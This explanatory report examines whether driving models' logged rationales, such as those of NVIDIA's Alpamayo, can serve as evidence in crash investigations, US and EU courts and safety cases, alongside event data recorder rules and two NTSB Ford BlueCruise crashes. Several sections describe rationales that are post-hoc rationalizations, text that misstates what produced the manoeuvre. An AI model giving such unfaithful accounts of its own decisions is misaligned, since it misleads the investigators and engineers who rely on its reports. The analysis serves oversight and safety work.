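# Driving Models' Stated Reasons as Evidence in Crash Investigation and Safety Certification

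## Driving systems that state their reasons, and who investigates and approves them

Some recent driving models produce a trajectory and a rationale each time they plan. The trajectory is the sequence of future positions that the model plans for its own car. The rationale is a short text that states a manoeuvre and the reason for it, such as "slow down for the red light". The model generates the rationale while it drives, unlike an after-the-fact explanation, which somebody obtains later by asking the model, or a second model, why the car acted as it did.

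If a car whose driving model states its reasons crashes, its log may hold a reason the model gave in the last seconds before the impact. Investigators must then decide how much that statement helps them find the cause. Developers face a similar question before any crash, when they argue that a system is safe enough for public roads and want to offer its stated reasons as part of the evidence.

A scenario used by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, shows why investigators might want such a record. A self-driving car with nobody inside hits a girl named Molly as she crosses a road alone, and there are no witnesses. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, argued that an explanation of what the car observed, and which road rules and signs it acted on, would give investigators clues to the cause. They had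 after-the-fact explanations in mind. A rationale would have one advantage over those, since it dates from before anyone knew there would be a crash to explain.

### From separate modules to one network

In a modular driving system, a perception module turns sensor signals into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and a prediction module estimates where each object will go. A planning module then picks a path, which a control module converts into steering and braking. Engineers can log and read the data passed between modules. After a crash with a pedestrian, they can check whether the object list included her and, if so, whether her predicted path crossed the car's. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had such records after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. They showed that the software had detected her more than five seconds before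 impact and had then kept changing its classification of her.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes the industry's shift from pipelines of isolated components toward larger integrated subsystems and end-to-end models. An end-to-end model turns camera images into a trajectory by computing a very large set of numbers, and no single number stands for a pedestrian, a lane or a right of way. Engineers can log those numbers, but they cannot simply look up whether the model had noticed a pedestrian.

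A vision-language-action (VLA) model restores some readable output, because it is one network that takes in camera images and text and outputs both language and driving actions. In a modular system, the planner works from the object list, so an error in the list is an error in the planner's input. A VLA model's trajectory may or may not depend on its stated rationale, according to how the developer built and trained the model, so the rationale doesn't replace the object list.

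### What Alpamayo 1.5 puts out

The chipmaker NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1.5 in March 2026 with open weights, so outsiders can download and run the model. Yu and colleagues note that research on driving rationales now commonly tests models from the Alpamayo family. According to the model's technical card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the backbone, which handles images and language, has 8.2 billion parameters, and the "action expert", which produces the trajectory, has 2.3 billion.

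By default, the model uses four cameras, two facing forward and two covering the sides. It receives four frames from each, spanning 0.4 seconds, along with 1.6 seconds of the car's own motion and any text instruction, such as a route direction. The software first shrinks each image to 320 by 576 pixels. These limits matter when someone later compares a rationale with the scene, because the default setup has no rear view and the images no longer show a cyclist who disappeared behind a van a second ago.

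Yu and colleagues write one planning step as

(c_t, τ_t) = f(o_≤t, ℓ)

where o_≤t stands for the camera images and past motion available at time t, ℓ for the text instruction, c_t for the rationale and τ_t for the trajectory. The trajectory consists of 64 points at intervals of a tenth of a second, so it reaches 6.4 seconds ahead, and each point carries a position and an orientation. Internally the model represents the path as a series of accelerations and curvatures, which keeps it to paths that a car could physically drive. A new pair follows at every planning step. A log of the last ten seconds before a crash could therefore hold many rationales, and they need not agree with one another.

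The texts are short. Two that Yu and colleagues collected read "Turn right because the one-way sign directs traffic to the right" and "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red". Each names a manoeuvre and a cause, though the second is close to circular. Neither gives a speed, a distance, a degree of confidence or an alternative manoeuvre. The model learned this style from about three million example rationales, which NVIDIA obtained from human annotators and automated labelling.

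The order of generation also affects what can be inferred from a stated reason. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page updated in August, the backbone generates the rationale first. The action expert then samples trajectories conditioned on the backbone's internal representation. That representation can reflect the rationale, but it also reflects the images, the car's motion and the instruction, so the trajectory can depend on information the rationale omits as well as on the stated reason.

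Wayve's LINGO-2 and the research models ORION, AutoVLA and SimLingo also combine language with planned driving, in differing designs.

### Which vehicles run such models in late 2026

The public record on production cars is thin, and some of it conflicts. Electrek reported from NVIDIA's January 2026 announcement that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would be the first production vehicle to ship with NVIDIA's entire driving software, "including the new Alpamayo reasoning capabilities", and would launch in the US in the first quarter of 2026. But NVIDIA's August reference page described the company's published Alpamayo models as cloud models that do not run in vehicles. Developers use them to train smaller models that can run on a car's computer, a process called distillation. NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027.

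Mercedes has begun to switch on its city-driving system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, for a select group of customers in California. Langness (2026), in *Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD*, reported the start of the rollout in mid-November, with the rest of the United States to follow by the end of 2027. NVIDIA describes the Mercedes CLA as built with its DRIVE AV software, but its August page warned readers against treating its DRIVE customers, including Mercedes, as Alpamayo customers. Public information does not establish whether the system writes rationales, whether the cars in California run a distilled Alpamayo model, or whether they would store its text if they did. None of this applies to Waymo, Tesla, Wayve, Li Auto or XPeng, which develop their own driving models.

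NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a two-billion-parameter model, published on 10 November, for the computer inside the car. The model generates a rationale "only when needed", which saves computing power during routine driving. An investigator reading a production car's log could therefore find no rationale for the critical moment. The gap might mean that the model had treated a dangerous scene as routine, or that the recorder had dropped the text. The investigator could not tell which from the log unless it also marked when the model had skipped the reasoning step.

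Einride (2026), a Swedish freight company, announced in October that it would adapt Alpamayo to its self-driving trucks. The model will first run in "shadow mode", operating live without controlling the vehicle, while Einride's engineers compare its outputs with those of their own planner and of human drivers. The company plans a live road evaluation for the second half of 2027. A rationale produced in shadow mode gives the reason for a trajectory that the truck never followed. Even after the trial, Einride intends its existing safety architecture to keep full authority over the vehicle, so an investigator would have to establish which part of the software was controlling the truck before drawing conclusions from the rationale.

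### Who was driving, and who investigates

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises throughout. A Level 3 system does the whole driving task within stated limits, but a human must take over when the system prompts them to. A Level 4 system needs no human backup within its limits, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are called automated driving systems (ADS), and Level 2 systems are called driver assistance.

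The Mercedes system is Level 2, and as Langness points out, the person in the driver's seat remains responsible. The car's stated reasons would cover only the system's part in a crash, so investigators would still need to know what the driver saw and did, and whether the driver had any chance to read those reasons. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving* that the two companies name Level 4 luxury-car services as a development objective. In a Level 4 car with nobody at the wheel, the car's records may be the only account from inside the vehicle.

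Two federal agencies in the United States investigate such crashes. The NTSB, which is independent, examines selected accidents, determines their probable cause and issues safety recommendations, which manufacturers are not required to follow. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes the federal vehicle safety standards, investigates suspected defects and can order a recall. One car's stated reason is only a small piece of evidence for NHTSA's purposes, because the agency has to decide whether a fault affects a whole model line, not just why one crash happened.

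Neither agency approves a new car model before it goes on sale, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal standards. Under the UN vehicle rules, which the European Union, Japan and others apply, a public authority must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold. The rules on recording vehicle data also differ. Omeiza and colleagues noted in 2021 that the NTSB had called for better event data recording in automated vehicles. They thought such recording could support "plausible and faithful explanations" in accident investigations.

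Much of the discussion of safety before a crash takes place in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a broad claim, such as that a robotaxi is acceptably safe on certain streets below a certain speed, and breaks it down into narrower claims that test results, simulations or design analyses can support. The developer's safety engineers write it, and independent assessors and, in some countries, approval authorities read it. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should cover, while ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. NVIDIA's August page already lists support for ISO/PAS 8800 requirements among the uses of rationales.

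### The developers' claim and the doubt about it

NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026) claims that causal reasoning in plain language "improves safety auditing" and builds trust. It gives the example output "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones". It cites no trial in which auditors who had the text found more faults than those who did not, so for now the claim is a plausible expectation.

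NVIDIA says more specifically on its August page that rationales help engineers diagnose whether a failure lay in perception, reasoning or action generation. For example, a car might drive through a crossing while a pedestrian is on it. If the rationale reads "keep speed since the lane is clear", engineers would suspect perception first. If it mentions the pedestrian but still recommends going ahead, the reasoning looks faulty. If it calls for a stop but the trajectory continues through the crossing, engineers would look at the action expert. They can't make this kind of diagnosis from a trajectory alone.

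The whole procedure assumes that the rationale is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the trajectory. Some of NVIDIA's own researchers have doubts about this. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 171 papers on reasoning in driving models. It argues that the main advantage of language is that people can read and check it, and that its main weakness is its loose connection to action. For models that describe the scene and then act, it names the core risk as "post-hoc rationalization", text that looks like reasoning although a separate planner or action head produced the manoeuvre. Engineers who read "the lane is clear" might then spend months trying to fix perception when the model had registered the pedestrian but the sentence didn't reflect it.

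One research group has tried to design a network whose stated reasons are the ones it acts on. Infobae's *El MIT creó un sistema para descifrar el razonamiento* (2026) describes CW-Net, a module that researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional inserted into a driving planner. CW-Net translates the planner's internal state into named concepts such as "near cyclist" rather than free sentences, and the final stage can choose an action only through those concepts. Eoin Kenny, the lead author, calls the result "causally faithful".

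A test on a private track showed that such a record can correct a wrong explanation drawn from a car's behaviour alone. Motional's car kept stopping as it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver concluded that it had recognised the cyclist. The CW-Net output indicated that the planner had not properly detected the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have ended in a collision. Emergency braking had stopped the car at close range each time.

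Alpamayo 1.5 has no such bottleneck between its words and its path. NVIDIA used training rewards to make the two agree, but they could also agree because both come from the same internal state, without the words influencing the path. Researchers have tested whether the words steer the car, and the results differ between models.

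## What a stated reason could be evidence of

Whether a rationale influences the car's driving matters a great deal for some uses and hardly at all for others. An investigator who only wants to know whether someone was on a crossing can use a rationale that the planner ignored, as long as the model's descriptions are usually true. To explain why the car braked, the investigator also needs evidence that the rationale influenced the planner.

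A hypothetical crash shows the difference. At 21:14 a robotaxi slows sharply before a crosswalk, and a van hits it from behind. The van's driver says the crosswalk was empty. Two seconds before the impact, the robotaxi had logged the line "Slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk."

### Four texts that can end up in one crash file

The logged line is a rationale. The next morning, an engineer at the company gives the model the logged video and asks, "Why did the car brake?" The answer may match the rationale almost word for word, but it is an after-the-fact explanation. The model generates it from the video and the question, so the question's wording can shape it. A lawsuit over a fatal explosion at a Houston factory in 2020 shows how hard a questioner can push for a particular answer. *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (Scarinci Hollenbeck, 2026) describes an engineer,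 hired as an expert witness by the manufacturer 3M, who used ChatGPT to prepare his report. His chat history ran to about 350 pages and included the request "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury found 3M 30 percent at fault.

Anyone weighing an after-the-fact explanation needs the prompts that led to it, but American courts have not settled whether the opposing party may see them. A federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered an expert in a case against Shell to hand over her prompts, but that order is on hold while the district judge reviews it.

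A third text is the written narrative that company staff include in crash reports. Under a standing order, NHTSA requires these reports for certain crashes involving automated driving and Level 2 systems. The writer knows how the drive ended and that regulators and opposing lawyers may read the narrative. The writer may also have copied the reason from the log, in which case the narrative's agreement with the rationale adds no support.

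Someone may also give the whole file to a language model that had no part in the driving. *Advanced Tool for Traffic Crash Analysis* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for rear-end crashes in which the vehicle in front had slowed down. The study used 277 of these crashes from a NHTSA database covering 2017 to 2022. One language-model agent reads the crash report, the coded data and the scene diagram, and writes a reconstruction. A second agent compares the reconstruction with the cars' event data recorder (EDR) records, which contain speed, braking and similar data for the seconds around a crash. This agent then works out which vehicle struck which, and which record belongs to the collision.

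The test focused on 39 difficult crashes, each with several EDR records. The system got all 39 right, while human researchers scored 92 percent, a difference of about three crashes. The team settled the correct answers using two researchers' annotations and AI-assisted labelling, so those answers were not fully independent of the kind of tool being tested. The result also concerns only who hit whom. The system has no access to a driving model's internal workings, so anything it wrote about why the robotaxi braked would be an outside analyst's inference.

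Omeiza and colleagues define an explanation broadly, as information presented intelligibly as a reason, or part of one, for an outcome. All four texts can meet that definition, so a reader learns very little from a label such as "the AI's explanation" in a crash file. The texts can also blend. A company employee might have a chatbot draft the NHTSA narrative from notes, much as a social worker did with an expert report in an English family case. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence Due To Concerns About AI Use* (2026), she maintained that the conclusions were her own, but the judge, who also found the evidence lacking in rigour, could not give it significant weight.

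Other text in the log may not state a reason. For example, the query that a Waymo car sent to a remote worker about a school bus in Austin was a request for help.

### Four claims the same line might support

The van driver's insurer, the robotaxi company and NHTSA would each want something different from the logged line. They might use it to support any of these claims:

- The system output these words at 21:14, two seconds before the impact.
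- A pedestrian was in the crosswalk.
- The system had registered the pedestrian.
- The car slowed because of the pedestrian.

To support the claim about the output, the company has to show that the log is intact, that its clock is right and that the line came from the model running in the car. The claim would hold even if the words were nonsense.

The claim that a pedestrian was there needs all of that, plus some reason to think that the model seldom writes such a sentence at an empty crossing. This is a question of grounding, meaning whether a rationale describes the scene accurately. Investigators can often check the video, in which case the rationale adds little. The rationale becomes useful when the video is missing or too dark to read.

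Even if a stated reason correctly mentions a pedestrian, the system may not have registered that person. Many of the model's training examples presumably paired crosswalks with pedestrians, so it could have produced the sentence from the painted stripes and a waiting car alone. To rule that out, investigators need evidence that the words depended on the image of this person, but not that the planner used the information.

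Of the four claims, only the claim that the car slowed because of the pedestrian requires full faithfulness, because it is about the process that produced the trajectory. The model might have registered the pedestrian but slowed for a braking car ahead, while the text mentioned the pedestrian because such texts usually do.

Each claim on the list demands more than the one before it, but a later claim can be true when an earlier one is false. If the model mistook a poster of a person for a pedestrian in the crosswalk, the claim that someone was there is false, but the system did register a pedestrian and may well have braked because of it. A false detection that led to braking could be the most important finding in the file for NHTSA, which looks for faults across a whole line of vehicles.

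### How far the line should move an investigator

Forensic scientists measure the weight of a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio. For a logged text, the ratio is

LR = P(text | claim true) / P(text | claim false)

The top of the fraction is the probability of finding this text if the claim is true, and the bottom is the probability of finding it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the text is worthless as evidence for the claim, since it was equally likely either way. To use the ratio, an investigator starts with the odds of the claim on all the other evidence and multiplies:

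odds after the text = odds before the text × LR

Suppose the robotaxi company has 2,000 test drives in which the car slowed before a crosswalk at night, and its engineers have established why it slowed each time. All the figures are invented.

| What happened in the test drives | Drives | Drives with the sentence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present; car slowed because of the pedestrian | 600 | 492 | 82% |
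| Pedestrian present; car slowed because of a braking car ahead | 400 | 308 | 77% |
| No pedestrian; car slowed for some other reason | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |

The model wrote the sentence in 800 of the 1,000 drives with a pedestrian and in 8 of the 1,000 without one, so the likelihood ratio for the claim that a pedestrian was there is 0.8 / 0.008 = 100. An investigator who had thought the claim as likely as not should now put its probability at about 99 percent.

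Now suppose the video confirms the pedestrian, and the only dispute left is whether the car slowed because of her. The ratio is 0.82 / 0.77, or about 1.06. The pedestrian was the cause in 600 of the 1,000 drives that had one, so the investigator would put the probability that she was the cause at 60 percent before reading the line and 61.5 percent after. The line is therefore almost no evidence of why the car slowed, though it was strong evidence that somebody was on the crossing.

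How strongly the sentence supports the claim that the system had registered the pedestrian depends on how often the model writes it when a pedestrian is present but the system has missed her. The table doesn't include that rate. If it is about as low as the rate at an empty crossing, the sentence is strong evidence of registration too. If the model often guesses from the setting that a pedestrian is there, the sentence is weak evidence.

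A high ratio can still leave real doubt. If only one night-time approach in 50 has a pedestrian on the crossing, the starting odds are 1 to 49, and a ratio of 100 raises them only to about 2 to 1. In this example, the sentence's absence is weaker evidence than its presence. The ratio when it is absent is 0.2 / 0.992, or about one fifth, so its absence cuts the odds of a pedestrian fivefold, while its presence multiplies them by 100. Rationales that name a single cause will often leave out things the model had registered.

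A repeated reason adds less evidence than it seems to. If ten successive rationales all mention the pedestrian, an investigator cannot multiply ten ratios of 100, because anything that misled the model at the first planning step probably misled it at the next nine. The ratios also hold only if the test drives resemble the crash. Figures from dry nights in one city are weak evidence about a crash in sleet in another.

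### Instruments, witnesses and experts

Investigators already know how to weigh several kinds of evidence that resemble a rationale, including speed values from an EDR. Both come from a machine with no interest in the result. But engineers designed the speed sensor to respond to one physical quantity, and they can test it against a known speed and state its margin of error. A rationale depends on the camera images, the car's motion, the route instruction and the phrasing common in the training examples. A wrong rationale may mention a person who does not exist, an error that cannot be expressed as a margin in metres or kilometres per hour.

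A driver's statement is closer in form to a model's stated reason, since both are in words. Xu and colleagues list fading memory, a limited vantage point and stress as the usual weaknesses of eyewitness accounts. A logged rationale does not fade, but it does share the limited view. If the car has only forward and side cameras, the rationale cannot account for a van behind it. The larger difference is that an investigator can ask the driver how far away the pedestrian was and which way she was walking. Putting those questions to the model produces a new after-the-fact explanation, which may be only a plausible continuation of the logged line.

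A rationale's timing is most like that of a cockpit voice recording, because both preserve words from before the accident. When a captain calls for a go-around, the other pilot hears the call and acts on it, and investigators can trace the order through to the control inputs. A VLA model's trajectory, however, may not depend on its rationale at all. Pilots also hesitate, contradict each other and swear, which gives investigators some idea of how sure they were. Rationales like Alpamayo 1.5's lack these signs. The cockpit microphone also picks up alarms and engine noise that no one on the flight deck mentioned, whereas a rationale contains only what the model wrote.

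Someone who offers the logged line to show why the car slowed is using it like an expert's opinion on cause. An expert has to set out the data and method behind the opinion, and opposing counsel can attack both in cross-examination. The logged line comes without any data or method to examine. American judges have nonetheless taken the expert as their main model for regulating AI output in court.

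### Machine output in American courts

Court rules matter here mostly in damages suits. Federal law bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports in those suits, so an injured driver who wants to rely on the model's stated reason has to get the log itself into evidence.

The rule against hearsay generally stops a witness from repeating in court what another person said outside it. The rule covers statements by persons, so it may not exclude a driving model's stated reasons. Furman (2026), a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, he wrote that hearsay law probably does not apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

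According to *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026), Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. He would close this gap by treating AI statements as hearsay. Some could still be admitted, because hearsay law has many exceptions. One covers a person's description of an event given while perceiving it. A rationale a driving model gives as it drives might fit that exception by analogy, but an answer it gave the next morning would not.

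The company's narrative already falls under ordinary hearsay law, because a person wrote it. The injured driver can generally use it against the company as the company's own statement, but the company will have a harder time using it in its own defence. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to let a railroad introduce its train driver's statement, given after a crossing accident, as a routine business record.

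A party who offers the logged line must also authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims it is. The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the line genuine. One accepted method, according to the text of *Rule 901* on Justia, is to describe a process or system and show that it "produces an accurate result". Under a related rule, a qualified person can certify the output of an electronic process in writing instead of testifying.

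Authentication establishes only that the system output these words at this time, but the word "accurate" in Rule 901(b)(9) has caused confusion about whether authentication covers more. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried called for the provision's repeal because he thought it didn't belong among the authentication rules. The committee's reporter agreed that the text mixes authenticity with reliability but advised against repeal, because it might disrupt the authentication of other evidence. Furman's report states that a certificate does not establish reliability. A company could therefore authenticate the robotaxi's log without showing anything about whether a pedestrian was there.

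Reliability is the business of Rule 702, on expert testimony. Under the amended text in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023), the party offering an expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

- The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
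- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

An engineer who relied on the rationale to explain the braking would have to meet the Rule 702 test. A fleet technician who only printed the log and read the line aloud might not have to, because Rule 702 does not clearly apply to AI output presented without an expert.

Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four requirements to that output. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting. It took comments until February 2026. The American Association for Justice objected that the draft could catch evidence courts routinely admit, such as location data and surveillance footage. Others feared that the cost of technical experts would favour the richer side.

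In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule and decided not to advance it. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" evidence instead of "machine-generated" evidence. It requires notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced the output, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) estimated then that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee heard from technology and legal experts on 15 October, and *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reported that the panelists struggled to separate "AI-generated" output from ordinary software. By early November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. No federal rule written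 for AI output is in force or close to taking effect.

The redraft is still the most detailed account available of what American judges might ask about a rationale. Its definition of AI covers systems that make decisions influencing real environments, which easily includes a driving model. The rule would apply only if the same evidence from a human witness would count as expert testimony, so it may cover some of the four claims and not others. Any bystander could testify that a pedestrian was in the crosswalk, but testimony that the planner slowed because of her would require an expert on the system.

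The committee's draft note lists what a judge should consider. The list includes:

- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case;
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce the output;
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have had access to the system.

The note advises judges to find a system's result unreliable in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it, though validation studies showing a low error rate could overcome the problem. A developer can measure how often a model's rationales are wrong about the presence of a pedestrian by comparing them with video. Measuring how often they are wrong about the cause of a manoeuvre is harder, because the developer would first have to establish the true cause in each test drive.

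Much of this burden falls on whoever offers the text as evidence. If the injured van driver offers it, he would need access to the company's model and test data to meet the burden. Many crash suits are also heard in state courts under state rules, and Bellin notes that the states have not agreed on a solution either.

The committee is holding a separate draft, Rule 901(c), in reserve for fabricated evidence. A party alleging that someone faked the log with generative AI would first need evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the log was more likely than not authentic. Baker Botts points out that only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had reported a deepfake challenge.

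An English court has raised a similar concern without a special rule. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court in *Abbott v MOD* (2026) gave no weight to expert evidence based on one AI tool because nobody could establish how the tool had reached its results. The firm adds that the court did not analyse the point in detail.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

EU Directive 2024/2853, the new law on liability for defective products, largely leaves national courts to decide what evidence to admit and how to weigh it, but it changes who must produce evidence and what happens if they don't. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

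Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain a court order requiring the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. The injured van driver could ask for the rationale, the video and the test results from which an expert could calculate a likelihood ratio. Courts can also require a party to present evidence in an easily understandable form. This encourages companies to present the rationale, which may be the only part of the model's output that a layperson can read, so a judge would do well to ask for the sensor data too.

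The claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but Article 10 makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence ordered, or if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely, and the court then presumes it. This provision seems likely to apply to a driving model whose decisions nobody can trace.

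The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. If the video showed an empty crossing, the logged line would help the van driver, because a system that writes about a pedestrian who isn't there is probably misreading the scene, whatever made it brake. If the video showed a pedestrian, the company could point to her presence without relying on the logged line. The company would have to show that the line reflects what the planner did only if it offered the line as proof that the car braked because of her.

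## What vehicles record today, and what a usable record of reasons would need

In the crosswalk example, the robotaxi company could produce the line about the pedestrian only because it had chosen to log it, which American law did not require. The only crash record that federal rules standardise for ordinary cars is the EDR file, which describes how the car moved and what its airbags and seat belts did.

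### What an event data recorder stores

The federal rule on EDRs, 49 CFR Part 563, dates from 2006. It doesn't require manufacturers to install a recorder, but it sets out what the recorder must store if a car has one. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety gave NHTSA an estimate that over 99 percent of vehicles do.

The recorder keeps overwriting a short stretch of recent data. It saves that stretch when an impact changes the car's speed abruptly enough to cross a set threshold, or when an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset goes off. A pedestrian weighs so much less than a car that hitting one may not cross the threshold. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), the latest amendment, lists 15 items that every recorder must store:

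- the car's speed, the accelerator or throttle position and whether the brake was on, all before the crash;
- the change in forward speed during the crash, 100 times a second for up to a quarter of a second, with its maximum and the time of the maximum;
- the state of the driver's seat belt and of the airbag warning lamp, about one second before the crash;
- the firing times of the two front airbags;
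- the number of times the car had been switched on, both at the crash and at the download;
- the number of impacts, the time between the first two, and whether the recorder finished writing the file.

If a manufacturer also records steering, anti-lock braking or stability control, Part 563 sets the recording period and sampling rate for those too. The rule doesn't cover automation, so a car can comply fully without recording whether a driver-assistance system was on, what it had detected or what information it gave the driver.

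EDR timing is also less precise than it looks. Part 563 allows the reading labelled "one second before the crash" to come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself. Suppose a separate log shows that the model wrote "slow down for the pedestrian" 0.6 seconds before impact, and the EDR shows the brake coming on at about the same time. Investigators could not tell from the EDR alone whether the car braked before or after the model wrote the sentence.

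### The move from 5 seconds to 20

In 2015 Congress told NHTSA to study how many seconds of data investigators need. The study found that five seconds covered less than 1 percent of the total time of intersection events, while 20 seconds would capture up to 95 percent of the stages of crossing an intersection, such as a rolling stop. In December 2024 NHTSA raised the pre-crash recording period from 5 seconds to 20 and the rate from 2 readings a second to 10, so each pre-crash item will have about 200 readings instead of about 10.

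The new requirement was due to apply to all new vehicles with recorders from 1 September 2027, but NHTSA delayed it in May 2026 after petitions from manufacturers and SAE. Each manufacturer must now meet it in 25 percent of the vehicles with recorders that it builds in the year from 1 September 2028, 50 percent the next year, 75 percent the year after that, and 100 percent from 1 September 2031. Small-volume manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033. *NHTSA Vehicle Recorder Rule Highlights Crash Data Protocols* (Haling, 2026) gave the same main dates at the end of October.

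The dispute behind the delay is relevant to any future record of reasons. An EDR holds its pre-crash data in temporary memory, which loses its contents without power. After the impact, it has to copy the data to permanent memory, though the car's electrical system may have already failed. Manufacturers argued that 20 seconds of data would need more permanent memory and larger capacitors to supply backup power during the copying. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that the change needed minimal software work and a little extra memory. NHTSA estimated the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per recorder.

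Despite that low figure, NHTSA took seriously the industry's warning that some companies might switch off their recorders until they could redesign them, which the rule allows. A future rule that set storage requirements only for developers who chose to store rationales would carry a similar risk. A company that disliked the requirements, or feared what its model might write before a crash, could stop logging the text.

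### What the NTSB could and could not read after two Ford crashes

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 show why it matters what a manufacturer chooses to record. Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which allows hands-free driving on certain highways. In San Antonio, Texas, the car hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars at about 72 mph and killed their drivers. Neither Ford braked or swerved.

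Each Ford had several devices that stored or sent data. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) sets out what investigators recovered from them:

| Source | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| EDR | 5 seconds before impact | 5 seconds before impact |
| Driver-monitoring module | 5 seconds before, 1 second after | 5 seconds before, 1 second after |
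| BlueCruise module | Nothing about the crash | 2 seconds before, 1 second of valid data after |
| Continuous data sent to Ford | Ended 5 minutes 30 seconds before | No part of the trip |
| Driver-monitoring data sent to Ford | Last entry 6 seconds before | Last entry 23 seconds before |

The BlueCruise module matters most for explaining why the car didn't brake, since it stores what the sensors detected and what the software requested. In San Antonio the module did not save its data, so investigators had no record of whether the car had detected the Honda, how confident it was or whether it had classified the Honda as moving. They also had no forward camera images. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power had stopped the module from saving, but police footage showed the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash. The NTSB could not determine the cause of the failure.

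The Philadelphia module did save its data, at five readings a second. Two seconds before impact, the combined camera and radar signal showed a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and off to the right. In the six readings from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, it showed no vehicle ahead. At 0.4 seconds, it showed a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead. The module's confidence rating stayed at 0, on a scale where emergency braking required 5, and the camera alone detected no threat. Investigators concluded that the late detection most likely came from the radar.

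A rationale could not have replaced those numbers. If the car had also written "keep speed since the lane is clear", the sentence would have matched the camera's result but left out the late radar detection and the low confidence that kept the car from braking. A rationale would have been most useful in the San Antonio case, but investigators there had no sensor data to check it against.

The NTSB also had only two seconds of data before impact, too little to properly assess how a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford had moved. The Hyundai's driver had swerved around the stopped cars, and the Ford may have had a clear view of them only after that. The six camera images were taken one second apart and measured only 120 by 160 pixels.

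Some stored values could mislead a reader. When the BlueCruise module finds no vehicle in range, the vehicle type defaults to "Moving", so the six empty readings in Philadelphia could be mistaken for detections of a moving car. The San Antonio driver-monitoring module rated the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence, although he had looked at the road for only about one of the last five seconds. The rating is good evidence of what the system concluded, but it describes the driver poorly. Similarly, a rationale that mentions a pedestrian may show what the system concluded without showing that a pedestrian was there.

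The module stored requests but not always their results. In Philadelphia it logged a request for a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the data do not show whether the driver saw or heard a warning. A log that recorded a planned trajectory but not whether the car followed it would have the same gap.

Investigators also needed Ford's help to get some of the data. NHTSA's *Light Vehicle Event Data Recorder Technologies* notes that Part 563 requires manufacturers to ensure the "commercial availability" of tools for reading EDR data. Police retrieved the EDR files from both Fords themselves, but Ford had to retrieve and decrypt the data from the other two modules. The driver-monitoring module also needed a special tool from Ford's supplier that is not on sale. According to the NTSB, investigators could not have established that BlueCruise was on without this help.

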